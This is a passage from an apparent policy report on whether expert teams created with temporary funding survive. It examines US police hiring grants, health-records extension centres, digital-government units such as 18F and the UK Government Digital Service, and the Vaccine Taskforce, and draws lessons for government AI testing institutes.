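The statistics count an agency as terminated whether the government loses its staff or moves them to another agency. For example, they count two decisions Congress made in 1995 as terminations. Congress eliminated the Bureau of Mines, along with its staff and most of its functions. It also ended the National Biological Service as a separate agency, but most of the staff and functions moved to the US Geological Survey.

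Closure rates are a poor measure of how much expertise governments lose, because an agency can be counted as terminated when its work continues or expands. The US government ended four agencies when it created the Drug Enforcement Administration as part of a bigger federal effort against drugs. Greasley and Hanretty count mergers as terminations because a new body has to earn its own reputation. By their definition, the Independent Television Commission ended when Britain merged it and four other regulators into Ofcom, even though Ofcom took over its regulatory work.

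The opposite error, counting an agency as a success when it has lost important responsibilities, is more worrying for AI oversight. Britain's Food Standards Agency would count as a success in these statistics because it survived a threat of abolition in 2010. But it lost its responsibilities for food labelling and for checking that food was what sellers claimed. The National Audit Office linked those changes to the later scandal in which horse meat was sold as beef.

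Carpenter and Lewis recognised that budget cuts can leave an agency "effectively dead" while it still exists. They excluded such cases because they thought them rare and often followed by formal closure. Experts' departures are harder to detect than budget cuts, and may be much more common. The American testing centre's renamings would not count as a termination under Lewis's definition, because the centre stayed within NIST, and its record would be the same whether its engineers had all stayed or all left.

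## Follow-up studies of posts and programmes after grants expired

American police forces kept about 80% of their grant-funded officer posts after the money had stopped and they were free to cut the posts. This is the best evidence of what happens to temporary posts, but researchers collected it within about two years of forces gaining that freedom, and they counted posts, not the people who held them. Weaker evidence comes from a survey of federally funded centres that helped doctors adopt electronic health records. Most of the centres that responded expected to continue, often with state money and different work.

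### The police hiring grants and their conditions

In 1994 the US Congress set out to add 100,000 police officers, mainly through grants to local forces. A hiring grant covered up to 75% of a new officer's salary and benefits for three years, to a maximum of $75,000. The local government paid the rest, and its share had to rise each year. Applicants also had to explain how they would continue after the grant ended, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Community Oriented Policing Services (COPS) Program* (2026). A town that follows this schedule is already paying a good part of the salary when the federal money stops, so the final increase is smaller.

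The grants also came with a retention commitment, which required recipients to keep the funded posts after the grant ended. At first, recipients only had to make a "good faith" effort. In August 1998 the Justice Department required forces to keep the posts for at least one full budget cycle, usually a year, after the cycle in which the grant expired (Koper, Moore and Roth, *Putting 100,000 Officers on the Street*, 2002).

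The commitment covered the size of the whole force. A force of 100 officers that won a grant for five had to stay at 105 and replace anyone who left. If five older officers retired and the force moved the grant-funded officers into their places, it would be back to 100, even though all five recruits still had jobs.

### What police forces planned in 1998

*The COPS Program After 4 Years* (Roth and Ryan, 2000) reports on telephone interviews with police forces in summer 1998, when few of their grants for hiring officers had expired. About 66% of respondents were certain that their force would keep its funded officers, and another 24% were almost positive. But 52% were uncertain about their long-term plans. About 37% expected to keep the officers by using positions that opened up, and about 20% by cutting posts elsewhere.

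The interviews took place just before the Justice Department defined the commitment, so some respondents may not have known that these methods could break the rules. Researchers estimated from their answers that forces would keep between 64% and 91% of the posts indefinitely.

The commitment also discouraged some forces from taking part. By mid-1998, the cost of keeping officers after the grant was the main reason forces gave for not applying. That cost led to an estimated 40% of withdrawals, or roughly 300 of the 761 recipients that had pulled out by March 1998. The forces that stayed were probably more confident than average that they could afford the posts, which makes their later record look better than a typical force's would have.

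### What police forces had kept by 2000

Koper and colleagues interviewed 1,270 police forces in summer 2000 and asked 638 early recipients of hiring grants what had happened to the posts. Only 277 of the 638 had posts whose grant and retention commitment had both ended. The researchers counted a post as kept only if the force had not made room for it by cutting another post or leaving one vacant. They counted posts as lost if the respondent couldn't answer.

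The table gives their estimates, with 90% confidence ranges in brackets. Small forces are those that serve fewer than 50,000 people.

| Measure | Small forces | Large forces |
|---|---|---|
| Officer posts kept after the commitment ended | 79% (70–86%) | 81% (63–91%) |
| Civilian posts kept after the commitment ended | 80% (62–90%) | 77% (58–87%) |
| Newer officer posts that forces expected to keep for at least five years | 66% (57–72%) | 76% (61–85%) |

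The civilian posts are the closest match to technical staff in an AI institute. They included crime analysts and other specialists as well as clerks and dispatchers. Police forces kept these posts at about the same rate as officer posts, but the estimates are based on only 89 forces.

About half of the police forces that cut officer posts did so because they were short of money. About a tenth blamed a change of political leadership, and none said that crime had fallen and they needed fewer officers. This fits the idea that posts end when the money ends, even if they are still needed. But only a few dozen forces had cut posts, so the percentages are rough.

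An 80% survival rate is easier to judge against how long ordinary police posts last. Employment records that forces sent to the FBI cover growth spurts between 1976 and 1993, before these grants existed. One to two years after a spurt, 72% to 81% of small forces and 87% to 92% of large ones still had at least some of the extra officers. Among the forces surveyed in 2000, 73% of small recipients and 76% of large ones had kept at least some of their grant-funded increase. In small forces, posts created with temporary federal money therefore seem to have been about as durable as other new posts, and in large forces somewhat less durable.

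The survey came too early to show whether the posts were permanent. Forces that won grants in 1995 needed time to hire, and many got extensions, so five years later about half of the early recipients still had no posts they were free to cut. Koper and colleagues projected that about 47,000 of the 61,000 officer posts funded by spring 2000 would still exist after 2005, with a likely range of 40,000 to 52,000. The projection depends mostly on what police chiefs expected to do.

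### How many officers the grants added

A police chief can truthfully report that all five funded posts still exist, even if the town would have hired three of those officers anyway. Researchers have to compare forces that spent grant money with similar forces that spent less or none to find out how many officers the grants added.

GAO's *Community Policing Grants* (2005) estimated that the grants added about 17,000 officers, or about 3% of all officers, in 2000, the peak year for spending. It used records from 1990 to 2001 and adjusted for how fast each force was already growing, the local economy and other federal money. Roth and Ryan's survey-based estimate was much higher, at between 36,300 and 37,500 extra officers by the end of 1998.

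GAO also estimated that the grants produced 88,000 extra officer-years between 1994 and 2001, an average of 11,000 extra officers in each of the eight years. An officer who served for all eight years counts eight times in the 88,000 total, which is easy to misread as close to the promised 100,000 officers.

Later research also found that police forces grew by fewer officers than the grants funded. *Assessing the COPS Office*, by Scheider, Spence and Hamilton, summarises a 2024 study by Steven Mello of 10,410 forces and the grants awarded from 2009 to 2016. In the three years after an award, a force grew by 0.30 to 0.45 officers for each officer funded, although more flexible models gave about 0.60. By the lower estimates, the government had to fund two or three officers to add one. The summary comes from the office that awards the grants, which had little reason to publicise such a low figure.

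These estimates mostly cover years when the grants were still paying, so they don't measure how many extra officers remained after the money ended. They do limit how many could remain. If 100 funded posts add 30 to 45 officers and forces keep four-fifths of them, 24 to 36 extra officers remain. This range is rough because it combines figures from grants in different decades.

AI institutes probably have less of this problem. A government that had no AI testers before the grant would not have hired them without it, so nearly every funded post is an addition. The problem could be serious if a ministry funded AI specialist posts at regulators that already employed data scientists, because a regulator could move existing staff into the new posts and save on its own budget.

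### What auditors found in 2025

The police programme has outlived its original funding authorisation, which ran only until 2000. Congress cut its hiring funds to zero in 2006 and 2007, then provided $1 billion in the 2009 stimulus law, according to the Congressional Research Service. The latest authorisation expired in 2009, and Congress has kept funding the programme without a new one.

By 2025 the main difficulty had shifted from paying officers to hiring them. In a survey for the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Office of Community Oriented Policing Services' COPS Hiring Program* (2025), 60% of responding forces that won grants in 2021 or 2022 reported difficulty hiring, while 13% reported difficulty paying their share. One force had 22 to 24 vacancies for about a year despite large pay rises. The audit also found that applications to the programme fell 62%, from 1,718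 in 2013 to 654 in 2023.

The federal contribution has not kept up with police pay. In 2012, Congress raised the maximum to $125,000 per officer over three years and has not changed it since, while pay has risen by more than 30%. Most recipients in 2021 and 2022 paid an average of 57% of the cost, more than twice the required 25%.

The higher a town's share of an officer's cost, the less its bill rises when the grant ends. The bill quadruples for a town that was paying 25% and rises by about three-quarters for one that was paying 57%. The frozen maximum may therefore have discouraged forces from applying while making the posts easier to keep for those that did.

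The retention commitment now lasts 12 months, and a force that breaks it may be barred from getting another grant from the same office for one to three years. This penalty matters little to a force that doesn't plan to apply again. After 12 months, any force can cut the posts without penalty.

The office that runs the programme reports how many officers it funds, how many forces have started community partnerships, and how much the money has increased their capacity for community policing. None of these measures shows whether the posts still exist after the commitment ends. After three decades and more than 136,000 funded posts, the programme's managers still had no routine way to tell whether its effects lasted. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General recommended that the office assess recipients' difficulties with hiring and retention, including their ability to keep the funded officers.

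### The health-records support centres

In 2009 the US stimulus law funded local centres to help doctors choose, install and use electronic health records. The American Institutes for Research's *Evaluation of the Regional Extension Center Program* (2016) reports that the government made 62 awards to 60 organisations. The centres concentrated on small practices, rural clinics and practices with many poor or uninsured patients. Most offered their help free because they thought doctors would be unwilling or unable to pay.

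Healthcare Innovation's *Can RECs Become Self-Sustaining?* reported that the federal health IT office nevertheless expected the centres to be "largely self-sustaining" by the middle of 2012. The end of federal support then moved several times. Around the start of 2014, the office gave centres until February 2015 to spend leftover money, according to *RECs Won't Finish Mission Without More Funding* (Mace, 2014). In Massachusetts, subsidised help was available until April 2016, according to the state centre's web page, *Regional Extension Center* (MeHI).

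An industry association surveyed the centres as their money was running out. Becker's Hospital Review's *Survey* reports that 39 people at 37 of the 62 centres responded, and that 85% expected to stay open, which would be about 31 centres. The share of the original centres that survived would then range from half, if all 25 that didn't answer had closed, to 90%, if they had all stayed open.

Much of the replacement income was also public money. About half of the centres that answered had already received state funds. Many had replaced a federal grant with a state one, which could also end. According to Medical Economics, others were charging membership fees and selling consulting services, and 28% of centres had run out of federal money by February 2014. About a quarter were forming partnerships with other centres.

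As their income changed, the centres planned to move away from installing record systems and helping practices meet the first stage of the government's standards for using them, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *What's Next for RECs*. Half named the second stage of those standards as their main focus, and a fifth named privacy and security. That work suited practices that already had electronic records, but those that hadn't started, many of them small or rural, risked losing the cheap or free help the programme was meant to give them.

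In April 2016 the federal office estimated that 90% of the centres would continue, according to the Health IT Caucus blog post *As funding ends Regional Extension Centers adjust business models* (2016). Nobody appears to have published a count of the centres still open a year or two later. Arizona's centre, which had helped more than 3,200 doctors and other providers, was due to close in June 2016, according to Health IT Answers' *Regional Extension Centers Closing*. Many others stayed open and took on new work, such as helping practices with changes to Medicare's payment rules, as Health Data Management's *Regional extension centers help providers prep for MACRA* reported.

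"Continuing" could therefore mean different things. Some centres had started from nothing with federal money, while others belonged to organisations that had served doctors for years and could stay open after they stopped helping with health records. A centre could also keep its name and clients after losing most of its advisers. The American Institutes for Research found that centres that had already shrunk worried about having enough people to continue their services.

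### What helped posts and services last

Money was the clearest influence on whether posts and programmes survived. Police posts were most often cut because of a shortage of funds, and health centres worried most about earning enough to replace the grant. The size of the police force made little difference in the first year or two.

Early local funding probably helps too, but data from the police grants can't prove it. In 1998 about 95% of respondents reported that the funded officers were already in the force's regular budget or would be by the time the grant expired. But almost every recipient had to contribute a rising share, so there was no comparable group that contributed nothing. About 12% of recipients in 2021 and 2022 got waivers from the rules on local contributions, but comparing them with the others would be misleading. They were in severe financial distress and would have found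 it harder to keep officers under any rules.

Mello found that grants increased the size of police forces more in counties with higher poverty, perhaps because these counties could not have hired the officers themselves. The same counties may find it hardest to pay the officers when the grant ends. A funder that wants the largest immediate effect might therefore choose recipients that are unlikely to keep the posts.

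A temporary team in an established host organisation can draw on other income and staff. Newly created health centres had to find money to recruit doctors before they earned their first federal payments, and some sought loans. Centres inside existing organisations could combine the work with other grants and use relationships they already had. These advantages should make survival more likely, although the evaluators did not compare closure rates.

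The centres also found that a respected local doctor, or "physician champion", helped them win over other doctors. The evaluation reports only that champions helped recruit participants, but they might also help a programme survive by persuading a hospital or state to pay for it.

### Why AI teams may do better or worse

The table shows what each of the main studies measured. None of them followed individual employees after a grant ended.

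| Study | Sample | Timing | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roth and Ryan | Police forces interviewed in 1998 | Mostly before grants ended | Plans for posts |
| Koper and colleagues | 277 forces with posts they were free to cut | Up to about two years after the commitment ended | Posts |
| GAO | Police forces nationwide, 1990–2001 | Mostly during grants | Total officers employed |
| Mello, in Scheider and colleagues | 10,410 forces | Three years after an award | Total officers employed |
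| DOJ Office of the Inspector General | Forces awarded grants in 2021 and 2022 | During grants | Difficulties with hiring and funding |
| Becker's Hospital Review | 37 of 62 health-records centres | As federal money ran out | Expected survival of organisations |

The difference between posts and people matters more for AI institutes than for the police. If a police force keeps 80 of 100 funded posts, cuts the other 20 without regard to who holds them, and loses 15% of its officers each year, only about 35 of the original 100 recruits will remain five years after they were hired. The force can cope because it trains new officers all the time and has experienced colleagues to supervise them. An AI institute with the same losses might have nobody left who had designed its main tests.

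AI institutes would also find it harder than police forces to hire replacements, because they compete with companies that pay several times as much. Police forces struggled to fill posts even though they recruit locally and compete mainly with one another and with ordinary employers. A fixed sum for each post would lose value quickly in the market for AI staff, as the frozen police grant did over a decade.

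Police grants also made up only about 1% of local police spending from 1994 to 2001, GAO estimated, so most forces had a large permanent budget to draw on. An AI institute may depend on time-limited funding for everything, including its managers and computing. If that money ended, it would have no permanent staff to take over the work.

The American testing centre is better placed in this respect. NIST's laboratory budget is about 80 times the centre's, so NIST could afford to absorb the team if its leaders and Congress wanted it to. An AI institute is a small expense for any national government. AI teams should therefore be less at risk than police posts were from lack of money, the most common reason those posts were cut, and more at risk from loss of political support.

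Equipment and software can outlast a grant more easily than staff can. The police programme also paid for computers meant to save officers' time. On average, large forces with fully working systems saved about as much time as planned, but half of them saved less, falling short by an average of 63%, Koper and colleagues found. An AI institute that kept its test software but lost its engineers might also get less use from the software than planned.

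The health centres also earned income by selling services to the people they helped, which would be awkward for a body that tests AI companies' products. Some of the centres also worked for Medicare as quality-improvement organisations. To avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, they helped doctors with health records for free and extensively documented their dealings with practices. An AI institute that charged companies for voluntary tests would have a stronger conflict, because a company unhappy with its results could switch to another tester. The institute might also spend more time on tests that companies wanted to buy and less on those that only the public needed, much as the health centres turned towards practices that already had electronic records.

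## Case histories of digital-government units

In 2011, twelve years before the first AI institutes, governments began to set up digital-government units, teams of technologists that build or repair public digital services. They staffed these units much as they later staffed the institutes, with engineers who could earn more elsewhere, often on fixed-term contracts. Since 2024, governments have closed two of the five best-known units, converted a third and begun to merge a fourth into a much larger agency. None of these four changes happened simply because a grant ran out. One of the closed units, the American team 18F, earned most of its own income.

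### What the five units had in common

Amanda Clarke's *Digital government units* (2019) compared the first six units, using public documents from 2011 to 2017 and interviews with five British officials. The sixth was Australia's. All six sat at the centre of government rather than in a department that runs services. They all released early versions of a service and improved them as people used them, preferred open-source code, and built components that many departments could share, such as a way to check a user's identity.

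The units varied far more in size and power. In 2017, budgets ranged from $12 million in Ontario to $140 million in Britain, and staff from 19 in the Canadian federal unit to 653 in the British one. Britain's Government Digital Service controlled IT spending and hiring across government, so departments had to follow its standards. Clarke found that 18F, the US Digital Service and the two Canadian units mostly had to persuade other officials to work with them.

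| | UK Government Digital Service | 18F | US Digital Service | Ontario Digital Service | Canadian Digital Service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | 2011 | 2014 | 2014 | 2017 | 2017 |
| Founding crisis | Repeated IT failures and a drive to cut costs | Failed launch of HealthCare.gov | Failed launch of HealthCare.gov | None; followed Britain | None; followed Britain and the US |
| Created by | Ministers | Head of the General Services Administration | White House | Provincial cabinet office | Federal budget announcement |
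| Money | Government budget | Fees from other agencies | Government budget | Government budget | Government budget |
| Contracts | No unit-wide limit known | Mostly two years, extendable to four | Two-year terms | Three years for its first head | No unit-wide limit known |
| Sponsor | Francis Maude, minister | Dan Tangherlini, agency head | President Obama | Top provincial officials, later Peter Bethlenfalvy, minister | A digital government minister, 2018–2021 |
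| Fate | Reorganised several times | Closed in 2025 | Converted in 2025 | Disbanded in 2024 | Merger announced in 2026 |
| What lasted | National website, shared code | Shared platforms, guides | A small team | Simpler rules for online services | Shared platforms |

Like the British and American AI institutes, none of the five began with a statute of its own.

### How 18F paid its way

18F grew out of a fellowship programme that placed technologists in US agencies for six to twelve months. Some of the fellows wanted to stay, and the failure of HealthCare.gov, the government's health insurance website, in 2013 persuaded officials that they needed such people permanently. In March 2014 the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles offices and purchasing for the rest of the government, launched 18F, named after its address at 18th and F streets in Washington.

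GSA paid for 18F from its Acquisition Services Fund, which other agencies refill when they buy goods and services through GSA. The GSA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of 18F* (2016) explains that this gave GSA reliable funding to sustain the programme "through administrations". The fund held $1.29 billion in early 2016, and 18F could draw on it without a new vote in Congress each year. In return, 18F had to charge agencies enough to repay everything it spent.

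18F's ability to cover its costs depended largely on its utilisation rate, which the staff handbook page *Organizational financial management* defines, in simplified form, as billable hours divided by available hours. Suppose an engineer costs $270,000 a year including overheads and has 1,800 working hours available. At $250 an hour, the rate 18F charged in 2025, the engineer breaks even by billing 60% of those hours. At 50%, the engineer loses $45,000 a year, and a team of 90 such engineers loses about $4 million.

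18F lost much more than that in its early years, as the inspector general's figures show.

| Fiscal year | Spent | Earned | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $8.7 million | $0 | $8.7 million |
| 2015 | $31.8 million | $22.3 million | $9.5 million |
| 2016 (first nine months) | $41.3 million | $27.8 million | $13.5 million |

18F's managers kept hiring while income fell short of their forecasts, and the team grew from 33 people to 201 in two years. Staff billed 48% of their hours, but the financial plan required 50% to 53%. That gap seems too small to explain losses of about a third of spending. Low prices probably contributed, since 18F set its rates partly to avoid putting off customers. 18F also risked not being paid, because in half of its 202 agreements the period of work began before everyone had signed. GSA's leaders replied that many new programmes in the fund lose money at first.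 An internal GSA inquiry later concluded that the fund was a proper source of money for 18F's parent service, but that the service's leaders had "committed gross mismanagement".

In 2016, 93% of 18F's posts were term appointments, which let it hire technologists quickly and without open competition. The first recruits would reach their four-year limit in 2018. Federal News Network reported that by March 2020 the team had shrunk from a peak of more than 225 people to just under 100. It had almost broken even in 2019, losing $600,000 on revenue of $32.5 million. Expiring appointments probably made the staff cut easier, although GSA described the cut as matching staff to demand.

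18F's effort to break even changed its work. Ashley Owens, then its acting head, told colleagues in 2021 that managers had reduced non-billable jobs and hired in a "scattershot" way to suit whichever projects would pay, according to Nextgov's *GSA’s Tech Shops Face $30M Deficit After Priority Change Last Year* (2022). The head of 18F's parent service, Technology Transformation Services, blamed the billing targets for much of the staff's burnout and told them to stop worrying about cost recovery. The service could afford this because a 2021 stimulus law had put $150 million into a fund that supported several of its programmes. In the first ten months of fiscal 2022, the whole service spent $30.4 million more than it earned. The stimulus money had temporarily relieved the pressure to break even, but who would pay once it ran out was still unsettled.

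### Why its income did not protect 18F

At about 1 a.m. on Saturday 1 March 2025, Thomas Shedd, the new director of Technology Transformation Services, emailed 18F's staff that GSA was eliminating the office. About 85 people lost their jobs according to Federal News Network's *After rocky history, GSA shuts down 18F office*, and about 90 according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA eliminates 18F*. Shedd called the office "non-critical" and cited a presidential order to shrink the federal workforce and a GSA memo on cutting "non-essential consulting". He wrote that the decision came with "explicit direction from the top levels of leadership" in the administration and GSA.

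Former staff think 18F was really closed for political reasons. A month earlier Elon Musk, then leading the administration's cost-cutting drive, had posted that 18F was "deleted" and shared a post calling it a "far left government computer office". The former staff's *Appeal of Terminations and Request for Processing as Class Appeal* (2025) alleges that GSA was retaliating for their perceived politics, their support for diversity programmes and their objections to giving new officials access to sensitive systems. They argue that their work "mostly paid for itself" and that agencies were waiting for projects worth tens of millions of dollars. They also say GSA advertised some very similar jobs within about 30 days. If so, the government still wanted at least some of the skills of the people it had just dismissed. The appeal was still pending a year after the closure, according to a statement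 from 18F's former staff (2026).

The administration had some grounds for calling 18F a consultancy, since its work included coaching and writing guides. But GSA's definition of non-essential consulting covered work that "merely generates a report, research, coaching or an artifact", and 18F also built working software. It helped the IRS create Direct File, which let people in 25 states file their taxes online for free. 18F's earlier losses are also a weak explanation for its closure, because Shedd's published remarks didn't mention them and the team had come close to covering its costs in 2019.

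18F sold its services to other agencies through a fund that let it operate without an annual vote in Congress. But the head of the General Services Administration controlled the fund and could abolish the office without the consent of the agencies that bought its services. The Office of Technology Assessment, by contrast, depended on annual funding from Congress, which closed it in 1995.

The fees did not make 18F free to taxpayers, because other agencies paid them out of their own budgets. Closing it saved the government money only if those agencies then went without the work or bought it more cheaply. If they hired more expensive contractors instead, the closure cost money. Either way, a minister or president looking for savings has little financial reason to close a unit that covers its costs, but 18F's closure shows that this may do little to protect such a unit.

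Permanent contracts didn't protect 18F's staff either. By 2025 the team had both term and permanent employees, and GSA dismissed them under rules for liquidating a whole office, which ignore seniority. According to the appeal, managers had first moved sixteen people to other jobs inside GSA. The closure therefore looks like a political loss rather than the result of expired money or contracts, although a change of party alone can't explain it, since 18F had survived all of Donald Trump's first term.

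### A takeover in Washington

The US Digital Service had stronger political backing than 18F and lost its original purpose sooner. In *Learning From the Legacy of 18F*, Eaves and Hartley (2025) compare it to the Marine Corps, because White House support let it enter troubled projects uninvited. They compare 18F to the Peace Corps, because it went only where agencies asked for it. The US Digital Service's closeness to the president also let Trump take it over on the first day of his second term, in January 2025. He renamed it the US DOGE Service and placed a temporary organisation inside it to advance the cost-cutting drive.

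That temporary organisation ended on 4 July 2026, but GAO noted in August that the order didn't end the wider service. The administration dismissed many of the service's original staff, and others resigned. Briefly's news summary *DOGE no longer has 'centralized leadership' under White House tech team* put the remaining team at about 50. Another Briefly summary, *US DOGE Service is hiring following mass workforce losses across the government*, put it at about 70 and reported that the service was recruiting again for two-year terms. The White House asked Congress in April 2026 for $35 million for the service, according to E&E News. The trade site People Matters reported that the service had been moving back towards the kind of public-service projects it did before 2025.

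Lewis's definition of agency termination does not cover the US Digital Service, because it stayed in the White House and kept some of its functions. The damage wouldn't show in its budget either. An AI institute that reports to a president or prime minister could likewise keep its office and funding while new leaders replace its staff and change its work.

### The British service after its sponsor left

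The UK Government Digital Service grew out of a clear crisis in government IT, which cost more than £16 billion a year in 2009. A committee of MPs called departments' IT purchasing a recipe for "rip offs". The new service depended so heavily on the backing of Francis Maude, the minister in charge of the Cabinet Office, that officials feared it would not survive even a reshuffle. But when Maude left in 2015, its budget nearly doubled from £58 million a year.

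The service's powers had brought it into conflict with departments. Clarke describes departments that rejected its shared tools and challenged its control of their spending, and there were frequent rumours that it would be abolished. Several senior leaders left from 2015 onwards, and some observers blamed these conflicts. The service responded by consulting departments more and planning to train 3,000 civil servants a year in its methods.

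The Government Digital Service has survived the departure of its sponsor, its founders and several prime ministers, though later governments reorganised it. In 2021 ministers gave its work on strategy and standards to a separate Central Digital and Data Office. In 2024 they moved both bodies from the Cabinet Office to DSIT, which was then also the parent department of the AI Security Institute. In 2025 they merged the two again under the name Government Digital Service.

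The UK's Government Digital Service may have survived because it controlled spending and ran GOV.UK, so closing it would have meant finding someone else to run the site. But Ontario disbanded its digital unit even though that unit also ran the government's main website and could set standards for new online services.

### Whether absorption spreads skills or dissolves them

Ontario broke up its digital service in March 2024. According to a government memo, the change "completes the alignment of digital services into the broader ministry". On this view, a successful unit becomes unnecessary once everyone else has learned its methods. The opposite view is that the skills depend on a team working together and disappear when its members scatter.

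The Ontario Digital Service's first head, Hillary Hartley, was a deputy minister who answered to the province's top civil servant and could quickly approve hiring and spending for a team of about 50. The service survived a change of government in 2018 but then moved between ministries almost every summer (Reevely, *Once unstoppable, government digital service reform hits a wall in Canada*, 2024). Hartley left in 2023. By the time it was broken up, the service was a division two management levels lower, according to Reevely's *Ontario government disbands remnants of Ontario Digital Service* (2024).

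None of the insiders who spoke to Reevely thought the work was finished. Ryan Androsoff, a co-founder of the Canadian Digital Service, also thought the Ontario unit's culture had not taken hold across the government and that the closure seemed premature, according to GovInsider's *Canada’s digital government journey at a crossroads*. The minister responsible did not respond to Reevely's questions. No independent study appears to have checked whether Ontario's ministries kept up the new methods.

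The Canadian Digital Service, which at first sent teams to work with individual departments, provides better evidence. The government's own evaluation found that these partnerships increased the departments' digital skills, but that departments struggled to sustain those skills after the teams left. MacEachern, a former senior leader of the service, describes this finding in GovInsider's *What it takes for the new Digital Transformation Canada*. The finding suggests that working alongside experts spreads skills, but that the effect fades unless a department has its own staff to continue the work.

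The Canadian Digital Service turned to shared tools that departments could use without its staff on hand. One of these, GC Notify, has sent more than 387 million messages for nearly 1,000 government programmes and services.

The Canadian Digital Service also shows that a team can stay together after a larger department absorbs it. In July 2023 the government moved the service from the Treasury Board Secretariat, an administrative centre of government, into the large department that pays federal benefits. Androsoff worried that it would lose its view across government. Three years later it was still running its shared tools. *Improving digital services with purpose and impact* (Canadian Digital Service, 2026), published on 25 August 2026, sets out the service's plan for the year ahead and mentions its upcoming tenth anniversary.

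Nine days later Prime Minister Mark Carney announced Digital Transformation Canada, which will absorb the service along with Shared Services Canada, the much bigger federal IT department, and other teams. Hemmadi (2026) reported in *Ottawa taps Patrick Pichette to lead new digital transformation agency* that a former Google finance chief would run the new agency. MacEachern thinks the merger could give the service the authority it always lacked, but also sees a danger that an organisation built to operate infrastructure will impose its habits on a team built to design services, and that the best people will leave.

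Both views of absorption are therefore partly right. Moving a whole team into a ministry can preserve its skills, as happened in Canada in 2023, but splitting it up relies on the receiving offices already having enough skilled people. Departments can also modernise without a central unit. Clarke points to Estonia and New Zealand, which became leaders in digital government without creating one.

### What outlasted the units

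Tools lasted best when another organisation was already running them. Before 18F closed, it had handed its parent service a hosting platform for agencies' software (Cloud.gov), a shared sign-in system (Login.gov) and a design kit for government websites. The parent service was still overseeing Login.gov and Cloud.gov after the closure, according to Briefly's *GSA backs off planned layoffs within its technology team after court order*, although Shedd had planned to halve his workforce. British code has also been reused abroad, in Canada's GC Notify, which combines it with additions from Australia and its own support for two languages.

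Unfinished projects fared worse. 18F's former staff say they had launched a trial version of a new National Weather Service website and were expanding it when they lost their jobs. Anyone who took over the code would have had to work out the remaining plans without the people who made them.

Written standards can survive if somebody keeps a copy. Former staff have put 18F's guides on their own website, so other governments can still read the advice on buying software, but GSA no longer has the team to update it. Ontario's service left changes in the law, including the removal of some requirements for ink signatures and posted documents. The American units also left hiring methods that other agencies could use, including trials in which working specialists assess applicants.

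Many of the people stayed in public service but moved to other governments. Hartley helped found 18F before going to Ontario, and Aaron Snow left 18F to lead the Canadian service. Members of the two Canadian units later joined the federal Treasury Board and the government of Yukon. After 18F closed, its staff took jobs in state and local governments, companies, non-profits and start-ups. Nobody has published a count, so it is unknown how much of their expertise the federal government kept.

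### Who tells these stories

Most accounts of these units come from people who worked in them. Hartley, who co-founded 18F and led the Ontario service, wrote about 18F's legacy with David Eaves and was a main source for Reevely's article, so several accounts that seem separate rely on the same person. MacEachern works for Public Digital, a consultancy that advises governments on such units and is led by former heads of the British service.

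Former employees know the work well, but they have reasons to remember it as successful. In Moynihan's *Requiem for 18F*, one says that four people saved the Defense Department $500 million with a three-day project. The post doesn't show how the savings were calculated or whether the department would otherwise have spent the money. A claim that large would need an audit before anyone relied on it.

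Sources critical of 18F can mislead too. The inspector general began the 2016 evaluation after several senior GSA officials complained about 18F, and some officials may have resented its freedom from their rules. Federal News Network blames 18F for false assurances to other agencies about the security of Login.gov. The inspector general exposed those assurances in 2023, but by then Login.gov belonged to a different part of the parent service. The financial figures and dismissal notices are more reliable than either side's opinion of the work.

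### From building services to judging AI

An AI institute lacks some advantages that digital-government units had. Millions of people use a government website, and departments notice when a shared tool stops working, but few voters would miss an institute. A text-messaging system can also do the same job for years, whereas AI tests soon go out of date.

Moving staff to other departments would also affect digital units and AI institutes differently. A web designer who moves from a central unit to the health ministry can design health services there. An AI evaluator who moves from an institute to the same ministry may have no unreleased models to test, because companies agreed to share them with the institute, not the ministry. Dispersing an institute's staff could therefore end its main function even if all of them stayed in government.

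18F's clients asked for its help and wanted its projects to succeed, but an AI institute has to be willing to tell companies, and sometimes ministers, that a product is unsafe. Digital Transformation Canada shows how these roles could conflict. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's announcement, it will use government purchasing to help Canadian AI companies grow, and will bring in private-sector experts for short assignments to build the public service's ability to "evaluate, procure, and deploy" new technologies. Those skills could help the government buy AI wisely, but an agency that has to help AI companies sell their products would be a poor place for the people who judge whether those products are dangerous.

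## Case histories of offices created with emergency or stimulus money

Emergency and stimulus laws can give a new office billions to spend and only months to hire people who understand what it is paying for. Britain's Vaccine Taskforce and two American offices, one for semiconductor factories and one for clean energy projects, recruited outside experts under these conditions. All three closed or shrank while there was still money to spend. The British government set up the Vaccine Taskforce as a temporary unit and deliberately closed it. The American offices lost staff in 2025 after a change of president, long before the projects they supervised were complete.

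### How the Vaccine Taskforce recruited

The British government set up the Vaccine Taskforce in its business department in April 2020 to secure Covid-19 vaccines, which did not yet exist. It began as a small group of civil servants. Kate Bingham, a life-sciences investor who became chair that May, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that they had little expertise in the pharmaceutical industry and no close relationships with vaccine companies. She testified that she relaunched the taskforce with a steering group of industry experts she chose and civil servants with particular skills. Within months the experts had cut a list of about 200 possible vaccines to about 15 and begun detailed checks on the companies behind them.

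In July 2020 the Treasury agreed to spend £5.2 billion, according to the UK government's *A review of the Vaccine Taskforce* (2023). By mid-November the taskforce had outline agreements for seven vaccines. Its specialists had given each a 5% to 10% chance of being safe and effective, but the British regulator eventually approved all seven.

The taskforce closed in September 2022. Three months earlier, the government had promised to retain the taskforce's "innovative approaches, skills and operating model", according to *Taskforce to merge with UK Health and Security Agency and Office* in Research Professional News. Staff who worked on vaccine supply were to join a new directorate in the UK Health Security Agency. The programme to expand British vaccine manufacturing went to the Office for Life Sciences, a joint unit of two departments.

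Lack of money doesn't explain the closure. The government had set vaccine budgets through to 2025, and the manufacturing programme alone had £429.5 million. The Office for Life Sciences' *Vaccine Onshoring Programme Monitoring Report 2022/23* (2025) put legal commitments at only about £94.5 million. The new owners therefore inherited most of the spending decisions and needed people who could make them well.

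### What Britain kept and what it lost

The taskforce's former leaders think the transfer failed. In November 2022 Bingham told MPs that things it had put in place "are being dismantled", according to The Independent. Clive Dix, her deputy and later the taskforce's leader, told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the activities behind the taskforce's success had "literally gone" (*Oral evidence*, 2024). By then the UK Health Security Agency had set up a vaccine evaluation centre. Dix said its staff were good testers but thought none of them understood what the vaccine industry was doing.

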